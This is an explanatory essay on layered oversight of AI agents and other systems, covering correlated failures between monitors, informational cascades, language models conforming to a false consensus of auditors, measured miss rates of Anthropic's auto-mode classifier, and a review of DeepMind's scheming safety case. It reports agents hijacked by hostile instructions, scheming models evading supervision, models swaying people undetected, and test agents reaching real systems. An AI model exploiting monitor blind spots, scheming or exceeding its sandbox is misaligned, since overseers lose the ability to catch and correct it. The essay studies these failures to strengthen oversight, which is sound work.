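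The justices might refuse a case for many reasons. The request may come too late, or the lower court's judgment may not be final. The decision may rest on state law, which the Supreme Court cannot review, or the facts may be too unclear. The justices may also want other courts to consider the question first. Different justices may refuse the same case for different reasons, and one who wanted to hear it may not record a dissent.

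The Court also had too little time to explain its refusals. In the three terms before Frankfurter wrote, it decided 701 cases on their merits and refused 3,554 requests for review. If the Court can hear only about one case in six, a refusal is better evidence of its workload than of whether the decision below was correct.

A refusal may be weak evidence that the decision was right. Suppose that 30% of the decisions brought to the Court are wrong, and that it hears 20% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. A refusal then lowers the chance that a decision is wrong from 30% to about 29%. These rates are invented, but they imply that the Court hears about one case in six, which is the share it actually heard. Ignoring such weak evidence is a sensible rule, especially since people tend to make too much of it. Frankfurter complained that the Court had to keep repeating the warning, and in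 *Agoston v. Pennsylvania* he added that laypeople were not the only ones who misunderstood.

A company could adopt a similar rule and tell reviewers that an action the monitor did not flag has not received its approval. This would be accurate for a monitor that examines only some actions or leaves many to the reviewer, but wrong for one that examines everything and never defers, because the absence of a flag then lowers the risk from 2% to 0.10%. If lawyers misread the Court's refusals even after repeated warnings, reviewers may well forget what the company told them.

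### What has to be known before silence counts

To stop a dangerous action, a backstop has to examine it, recognise the harm, be willing to intervene, have the power to do so and act in time. If any of these conditions is missing, the backstop may stay silent or fail to stop the action even though it is dangerous. The table gives an illustrative probability for each condition, assuming the previous ones hold.

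| Condition | How the monitor could fail to meet it | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | It scans payments but not changes to databases | 90% |
| Detection | It examines the action but does not recognise the harm | 95% |
| Willingness | It leaves the case to the reviewer | 90% |
| Power | It tries to block the action but lacks permission | 95% |
| Time | The payment goes through before the scan is complete | 90% |

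All five conditions hold together only 66% of the time, even though each looks likely on its own. If the reviewer hears nothing whenever any of them fails, the risk after silence is 0.71%, about seven times the risk calculated from the 95% detection rate alone. Vendors and developers who report only a detection rate leave out the other four conditions.

The company cannot learn these probabilities from the monitor's silence, because silence looks the same whichever condition has failed. The company can learn about them by planting harmful actions that cannot take effect, as in the sentinel scheme described earlier, and counting how many the monitor stops. If the monitor stops 10 out of 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it stops 100 out of 100, its miss rate is unlikely to exceed 3%, and the risk after silence is then at most about 0.06%.

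Such a test covers only the kinds of harm that the company thinks to plant. The company also has to run it under ordinary conditions, with the reviewer on duty. A monitor that relies on the reviewer to catch dangerous actions might stop every planted action when no reviewer is available, but only half of them when one is.

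## Shared blind spots and copied judgments among layers

The earlier calculation for two silent monitors assumed that they err independently, which makes the second approval as strong a signal as the first. But layers often find the same cases hard, and a layer that sees an earlier verdict may copy it. In both situations, a second approval adds less evidence than the first, and sometimes none.

### Why separate layers miss the same cases

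Software engineers studied this problem long before AI oversight. They hoped to make critical software safer with N-version programming, a method dating from 1978 in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the method's cost confined it mostly to safety-critical systems, and that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write code cheaply.

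Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart does not make their programs fail independently. Take one input, and let θ be the fraction of all programmers who might do the job whose program would fail on it. This fraction measures how difficult the input is. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

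P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which would be the joint failure rate if the layers failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

The same formula applies to two layers of oversight, with harmful actions as the inputs. Suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful actions on average, but a tenth of all harmful actions are much harder to recognise than the rest.

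| Kind of harmful action | Share of harmful actions | Each layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.8% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.3% |

If the two layers' misses were independent, 1% of actions would get past both. Variance in difficulty adds 7.3 percentage points, for a total of 8.3%, even though neither layer influences the other. An action that the first layer misses is probably hard to catch, so the second layer will probably miss it too.

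If the table describes the reviewer and the monitor, the monitor catches 90% of all harmful actions but only 17% of those the reviewer lets through, so β is 17%. A company that uses the 90% from a vendor's report as β will overestimate what the monitor adds. The expected loss per action is $2.00 with one layer and $1.66 with two, but it would be $0.20 with two independent layers.

The second approval is also weak evidence. If neither layer ever blocks a harmless action, one approval lowers the risk from 2% to 0.20%, and a second lowers it only to 0.17%. Two independent approvals would lower it to 0.02%. More layers of the same kind help slowly. The company would need 25 such layers to bring the missed share below the 1% that two independent layers would miss.

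A company can measure the overlap by planting harmful actions and counting how many both layers miss. Out of 1,000 planted actions, each layer in the table would miss about 100. If the layers failed independently, both would miss about 10 of the same actions. At the rates in the table, both would miss 83, a difference the test would easily detect. The method stops working when failures are very rare. If each layer misses one action in 1,000, independent layers would both miss only one in a million, and nobody can plant enough actions to check that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must be this reliable, and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

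### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

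Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs had failures that overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed every one of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed the same test.

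Several programmers made the same mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Neither mistake came from the specification. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

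The extra programs were still useful. According to the published failure counts, the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a pair with one program from each university failed together on an average of 11. That is about 30 times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, but a system that fails only when both programs fail would have avoided about 98% of the average program's failures.

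Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. They did not claim that the excess of joint failures would be the same elsewhere. But their result does show that we can't assume people's failures are independent just because they worked separately.

### Making the layers differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from the same population and use whatever methods they like. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each program to come from a different method of development, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. Write p₁ and p₂ for the average failure rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the difficulty of an input under each method. Then

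P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

Suppose again that each of two layers misses 91% of one tenth of harmful actions and 1% of the rest, but that the hard tenth is different for each. Each layer alone still misses 10% of harmful actions, but together they miss only 0.19%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent and 8.3% if the hard tenth were the same for both.

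Whether different methods produce different failures depends on the source of the difficulty. For example, a new programming language would not have helped a student who forgot that three points in a line can form an angle of 180 degrees. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish between leaving teams free, in the hope that they will differ, and forcing them to use different tools and methods. They found the industrial evidence encouraging but weak. Several safety-critical systems used diverse software and had no reported catastrophic failures from software design faults, but a single carefully built program might have done as well.

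Separation also has a drawback. Airbus used diverse software in several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

A company can make its reviewer and monitor differ without rebuilding either, by telling the reviewer which actions the monitor is bad at catching. Suppose the monitor has the miss rates in the table above, while the reviewer is equally good at catching both kinds of action and can tell them apart. A reviewer who knows only the monitor's average catch rate of 90% chooses a vigilance of 0.08 for every action, and 9.2% of harmful actions get through. A reviewer who knows the two separate rates chooses 0.008 for the easy kind and 0.73 for the hard kind, and only 3.4% get through. The reviewer bears 4% of the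 loss in both cases. The extra effort costs about 2 cents an action, and the company's expected loss falls by $1.17.

### A simple layer that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a different kind of pair, in which one channel is complex and will sometimes fail, and the other is so simple that it may contain no faults. Littlewood had helped assess a protection system with this structure at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main shutdown system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor.

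Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails when needed, and pB the probability that the simple channel has any fault. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty simple channel, namely that it fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple channel has a fault is a fixed fact about its design, so a failure of the complex channel on a hard case does not make a fault more likely when pA and pB are known. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

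P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The variance of difficulty does not appear, because the second probability concerns the simple channel's whole design, not its performance on one case.

A company might add a rule that blocks every payment to an account outside an approved list. If its monitor misses 10% of harmful payments and there is a 5% chance that the rule has any flaw, the probability that a harmful payment gets past both is at most 0.5%. The rule differs from one that misses 5% of harmful payments because it most likely never fails, but may fail repeatedly if it is flawed.

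The two layers may still share a mistake about what they are supposed to prevent. For example, the approved list might contain a fraudster's account, which both the rule and the monitor would treat as safe. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes, which gives an approximate upper bound of C + pA × pB. If C is 1%, the bound rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and most of it comes from the shared mistake. Such a mistake is a version of the common-mode failure that Sagan warned about at nuclear facilities.

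When an assessor has to estimate pA and pB, doubts about the two channels may be connected. An assessor who sees the monitor fail may suspect that its designers misunderstood the task, and then trust the rule less as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this further difficulty in a follow-up, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

The method is also hard to apply to general oversight. A rule can block every payment to an unlisted account, but nobody can write a simple rule that recognises every harmful action.

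### Language models with the same errors

Layers that use models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

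Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question that both got wrong.

The difficulty example suggests why better layers might share more of their misses. If improvements eliminate the misses on easy actions but not those on hard ones, each layer's miss rate falls from 10% to 9.1%, but the share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses rises from 83% to 91%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern, since two good models that gave the right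 answer would both be marked wrong.

These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They do not measure how often both are wrong, so they do not directly give the joint miss rate in an oversight system. If layers only judge whether an action is harmful, two layers that both miss the harm always give the same wrong answer, so this measure would be 100% even for independent layers.

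*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have made all 15 wrong on only about one question in 33,000.

A majority vote among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When models failed on a question, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer, so the correct minority was often outvoted. In an oversight system where any layer can block an action, a correct minority would be enough to stop a harmful one, but a single mistaken layer could also block harmless work.

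Shared errors also affect how one model judges another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others against its own answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct. A company that asks a stronger model to estimate how often its agent is wrong may therefore get too low an error rate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and that the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. This is a reason not to choose a monitor that closely resembles the agent, although the correlation does not show how many bad answers a judge accepts because of similarity.

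### When each layer copies the last

Layers that judge independently can also fail together if later layers see earlier layers' decisions. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how sensible people may ignore their own information and follow those who went before them, which they called an informational cascade.

Suppose several reviewers in turn examine an action that is as likely to be harmful as harmless. Each privately reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time and sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a reviewer follows their own judgment.

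1. The first reviewer thinks the action is harmless and approves it. The odds that it is harmless are now 4:1.
2. The second reviewer also thinks it is harmless and approves it. The odds are now 16:1.
3. The third reviewer thinks the action is harmful. That judgment alone would make harm four times as likely as not, but combined with the two approvals, it leaves odds of 4:1 that the action is harmless. The third reviewer therefore approves it.
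4. The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have approved the action whatever they thought. The third approval is uninformative, so the fourth reviewer is in the same position and approves it too.

After ten approvals, the odds that the action is harmless are still 16 to 1, whereas ten independent approvals would have raised them to about a million to 1. Someone who sees only the list of approvals cannot tell whether they were independent.

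For 4% of harmful actions, the first two reviewers both wrongly approve, and every later reviewer does the same. Including cases where early disagreements cancel out first, about 6% of harmful actions eventually start a cascade of approvals, however many reviewers the company adds. If nine reviewers voted without seeing each other's verdicts, the majority would wrongly approve only 2% of harmful actions.

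A cascade can end suddenly because it depends on little evidence. One credible new fact, such as a log showing that the first reviewer never opened the file, may lead the next reviewer to trust their own judgment.

Hiding earlier verdicts prevents this kind of copying, and in the chemical-plant experiments it was also associated with more careful second checks. But it does not help with cases that are hard for every layer.

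### Language models and a false consensus

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested whether language models abandon a correct answer when they believe others have agreed on a wrong one. Each model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a long, distracting computer log. Every version of the task began with a wrong code, presented as an unverified guess.

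Shehata and Li told three models that between zero and five named AI auditors would evaluate their answers and correct any errors. When there were two or more, the model also read that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong code. The auditors did not exist. Each model attempted 300 tasks with 25 combinations of auditors, producing 22,500 recorded attempts, or trajectories. The tasks used background text from three sources, and the table gives the range across them.

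| Model | Correct with no auditors | Correct when two auditors agreed on the wrong code | Adopted the wrong code with two auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98–100% | 9–43% | 46–74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87–100% | 59–83% | 17–28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52–100% | 50–100% | 0% |

With no auditors, no model adopted the wrong code in more than 2% of attempts, so the claimed agreement made the difference, not the code itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly with one kind of background text, but about equally poorly with and without auditors. Susceptibility to a false consensus therefore varies greatly between models, and a company cannot know whether its own monitor is vulnerable without testing it.

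The copying does not look like a sensible cascade, in which a reviewer follows others because their combined evidence is stronger than its own. GPT-5.4 could find the right code almost every time by itself, so it had little reason to defer. With one kind of background text, it still cited most of the facts that led to the right code in its written reasoning, but gave that code in only 23% of attempts. In one case, reversing the order of two auditors' names raised accuracy from 37% to 61%. A larger consensus did not have more effect either. GPT-5.4 and Gemini both adopted the wrong code less often with five auditors than with two, although the mix of auditors also differed.

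Which company made the auditors had no consistent effect. With one kind of background text, Gemini did worse when all five auditors were Gemini models than when all five were GPT models. GPT-5.4 did worse with GPT auditors on one set of texts and better on another.

Shehata and Li call their results a bystander effect and loafing, by analogy with people who make less effort in a group. But with one exception, accuracy fell sharply only when models read a stated verdict. Those declines measure conformity to the verdict, not a tendency to take less care because someone else will check later.

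The condition with a single auditor is closer to the reviewer's situation, because the model expected a later check but had no verdict to copy. Accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 fell from 98% to 25%, although it adopted the wrong code in only 7% of attempts. The experiment does not explain that drop. It also did not vary how reliable the auditor was supposed to be, so it cannot show whether a model is less careful when it expects a more reliable auditor.

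## Layered oversight at AI developers and in law

AI developers now combine many of the layers examined so far. They ask users to approve an agent's actions, run classifiers (AI models that label actions as safe or dangerous), review suspicious sessions afterwards and hire outsiders to test the result. Anthropic has described how it does this for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

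### How Anthropic stacks its checks

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a classifier decides whether to allow an action, instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the layers of oversight.

| Layer | What it does |
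|---|---|
| Permission rules | Let through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and some that the user has approved in advance |
| Input scan | Looks for hostile instructions in the files and web pages the agent reads, and warns the agent about them |
| Classifier | Blocks actions that look dangerous and that the user did not ask for |
| User | Takes over after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session |

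The user used to be the first check and is now meant to catch what the classifier misses. But the agent can edit files within a project without the classifier checking the edits, partly because the user can inspect them later. This is deference as defined earlier, and it is safe only if users do inspect the edits. They have less reason to do so if they believe the classifier has examined everything.

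Anthropic also limits the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's actions. This excludes the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. The limit removes one way for a layer to copy the previous layer's judgment, but it does not remove shared blind spots, since the classifier was also a Claude model.

Across 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

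The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are also harder for the classifier to recognise, it would miss more than 17% of them, and they are the cases where users most need it.

The classifier runs a quick filter, then takes a slower look at whatever the filter flags. The quick filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses in return for far fewer false alarms.

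Outside testers form a further layer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept part of the test set secret, so the improvement is unlikely to have come only from tuning the classifier to known cases.

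A second company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hostile instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no additional safeguards, so another layer had almost nothing left to prevent. The test was more informative about OpenAI's agent, Codex. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access and 6% when an automated reviewer checked its actions, so the reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

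Public documents rarely give this much detail about how checks fit together. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. Records of what an agent had done were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear when someone could step in, and only four whether the check on the agent's work was independent of the agent. Checks that the documents don't disclose may exist and work well. But as the previous section showed, nobody can tell how much protection two layers provide together without knowing how independent they are.

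### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and it takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. Its earlier account of auto mode gave the figure as 93%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. In the running example, where 2% of actions are harmful, a reviewer who rejected every harmful action and nothing else would approve 98% of actions, while one who caught only 8% of the harmful actions would approve 99.8%. Large differences in vigilance therefore barely change the approval rate, which can also fall when users reject harmless actions they don't want.

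Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that the same people are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting a plan may only mean they would prefer a different approach.

Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In those sessions, users had given up reviewing individual actions in advance, rather than just reviewing them less attentively. This isn't clearly moral hazard, because switching off the prompts did not replace them with a classifier. Some users may have trusted the agent itself, while others may have decided that the interruptions were worse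 than the errors they prevented.

### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (the periods between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

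In Anthropic's interpretation, people change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. A new user who approves each step can reject a bad one when asked to approve it, and so seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

The figures are consistent with this, but they do not show that experienced users catch as many errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), while another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. Someone can steer an agent attentively towards a working program without watching for harmful actions, and an interruption may come too late to stop one.

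The comparison may also reflect who kept using the product, since people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

A fall in interventions is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the running example, a reviewer intervenes in a fraction pe of actions, the error rate times vigilance. A 39% fall could mean that the agent made fewer errors, that people caught a smaller share of them, or both. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know how many errors people missed, which it could measure by planting errors.

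Anthropic also studied agents that other companies built on its models, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as a task gets longer, so people may review least often on the tasks where errors are hardest to spot. An AI model made these classifications from partial records, and some companies may check the finished work in ways Anthropic cannot see.

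### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic also reports a direct measurement. A research company paid 1,053 people to take part in a coding study. The participants knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The table includes some figures that Anthropic did not state, calculated by subtraction.

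| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fading attention, since nobody's incentives had changed. But people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so careless testers may be overrepresented among the later cases.

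The table also shows that a person would add little to the classifier. Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They had not seen its verdicts, so they were not copying it. The commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, as the theory of varying difficulty predicts. If testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed with the same care, 110 dangerous commands would have got through instead of 116.

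These results measure how vigilant people are without a backstop, so they don't measure moral hazard. The testers' vigilance was far below the 80% in the running example. At that level, it is hard to argue against a backstop, because the earlier formula implies that a monitor cannot increase the number of missed errors if the reviewer alone would catch half of them or fewer.

Real users may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. In its earlier account, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and both documents advise people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. But such changes are rare, so people who follow this advice will get little practice at reviewing.

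Evidence from actual use also favours auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. Anthropic, which benefits when people let the agent run for longer, published all these results in a product announcement.

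### Telling a model that it is not the last safeguard

A developer can also tell the AI model about the other layers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the model should think and behave, says that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude often have independent safeguards. The constitution also treats helpfulness as very valuable, and a model that acted as if it alone could prevent harm would refuse many reasonable requests.

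This is the efficient division of labour described earlier, so the instruction is sensible if the other safeguards work and the people running them do not expect Claude to do most of the refusing. But a business that chooses Claude for its reputation for caution may leave out a filter it would otherwise have installed, and Claude would then be allowing for a safeguard that does not exist.

The constitution instead sets fixed prohibitions for a few of the gravest dangers, such as help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. This limits the model's reliance on other layers in the cases where a miss would do the most damage.

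It is an open question whether such a statement makes a model less careful. Shehata and Li found little change in most cases in their test with a single auditor. But that task had one correct answer, while a decision to refuse a request depends on how the model weighs a possible harm.

### The oversight behind a safety case

Developers also rely on human oversight in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerning scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

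The argument is that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm by scheming. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities, so it could not do so even if it tried.

The stealth requirement depends on oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and that a model under similar supervision would need to be at least as skilled to do the same. If the supervision is weaker, a less stealthy model could do serious harm, and a model's failure on the tests would be less reassuring.

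Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning openly, but concluded that the standard of human oversight was "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind cited threat modelling and examples as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in its paper. The paper also did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut the model down.

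The reviewers gave examples of ordinary oversight failing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a software error. The damage from CrowdStrike's update exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss did not. Both cases show that a harmful change can pass through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. Because they were accidents, they do not show how often oversight stops people who intend harm.

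The reviewers also doubted that AI agents would get as much supervision as employees. Agents work faster than employees and produce more than people can read, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake. People may trust them more over time, and companies save money by checking less. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these problems itself. In its tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

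Accepting the safety case's conclusion that a model cannot scheme also gives a company less reason to supervise the model closely, even though the conclusion holds only if supervision is close. This is the mismatch described earlier between a monitor and a reviewer who each expect the other to act, except that one of the two layers is now a written argument. The reviewers' proposal to limit the claim to a specified environment with specified checks would help, because the claim would then lapse if the checks changed.

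The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, or that anyone at DeepMind supervised it less because of the safety case. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached real systems. The boundary around a test is also a layer of oversight, because staff who believe that an agent cannot reach anything real have less reason to watch it. The incidents show that this boundary failed, but that alone is not evidence of reliance. To establish reliance, an investigator would have to identify who expected the boundary to hold and which other check they relaxed or left out as a result. Without that, an ordinary mistake in setting up the tests would explain the same events.

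### What European law asks of the overseer

The law increasingly requires a person to oversee AI systems. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

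These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 sets its strictest oversight requirement for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera images. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification prevents the copying described earlier, but each person may still take less care knowing that the other is also checking, and both may be misled by the same poor photograph.

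*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an overseer to reduce risk. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions and want to reduce the risk.

Different causes of falling vigilance correspond to different conditions. A bored overseer whose mind wanders lacks self-control in this sense. An overseer who relaxes because they expect a monitor to catch errors may have power, knowledge and self-control, and lack only enough motivation to prevent the harm. Article 14 mostly addresses power and knowledge. A provider can supply a stop button and clear instructions, but has little influence over whether the overseer's employer rewards careful work or fast approvals.

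### Who pays when the overseer fails

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that when an overseer misses an error, current rules tend to make the overseer a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a system that nobody could have supervised reliably. One example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver was streaming a television programme at the time of the crash, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

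The driver neglected her task, so the case does not show that overseers are blameless. Htin argues that people cannot meet a legal requirement to stay constantly vigilant over a mostly reliable machine.

American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. Under it, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the running example, the formula gives the same result as the efficient benchmark described earlier. Omitting full care is negligent with a 90% monitor but not with a 99% one.

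A court would need to know how much care the reviewer took and how good the monitor was, and it may know neither. Htin therefore proposes duties that a court can verify. Companies that use AI would have to give overseers a workable role and train them on the system's failures. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they showed that they had followed a recognised standard. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures. These rules would move some of the burden away from the individual, but they could encourage companies to produce the right documents instead of checking whether their safeguards work.

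*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) examines how liability should be divided between an AI system's manufacturer and its user. In its economic model, the manufacturer chooses the system's accuracy and price, and the user chooses how much effort to put into their own judgment. A bad decision harms a third party. Nobody can observe the user's effort, so a court cannot directly punish a lack of it.

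If the user knows how accurate the system is, making the user bear the whole loss gives the best result. The user then takes the right amount of care and will pay more for a system that makes losses less likely, so the manufacturer profits from the right amount of accuracy even though it is not liable.

This no longer holds when users overestimate the system. They take too little care, and the manufacturer can exploit their mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. Making the manufacturer bear part of the loss can sometimes help. It reduces what the manufacturer gains from the mistake and, under some conditions, also leads users to make more effort.

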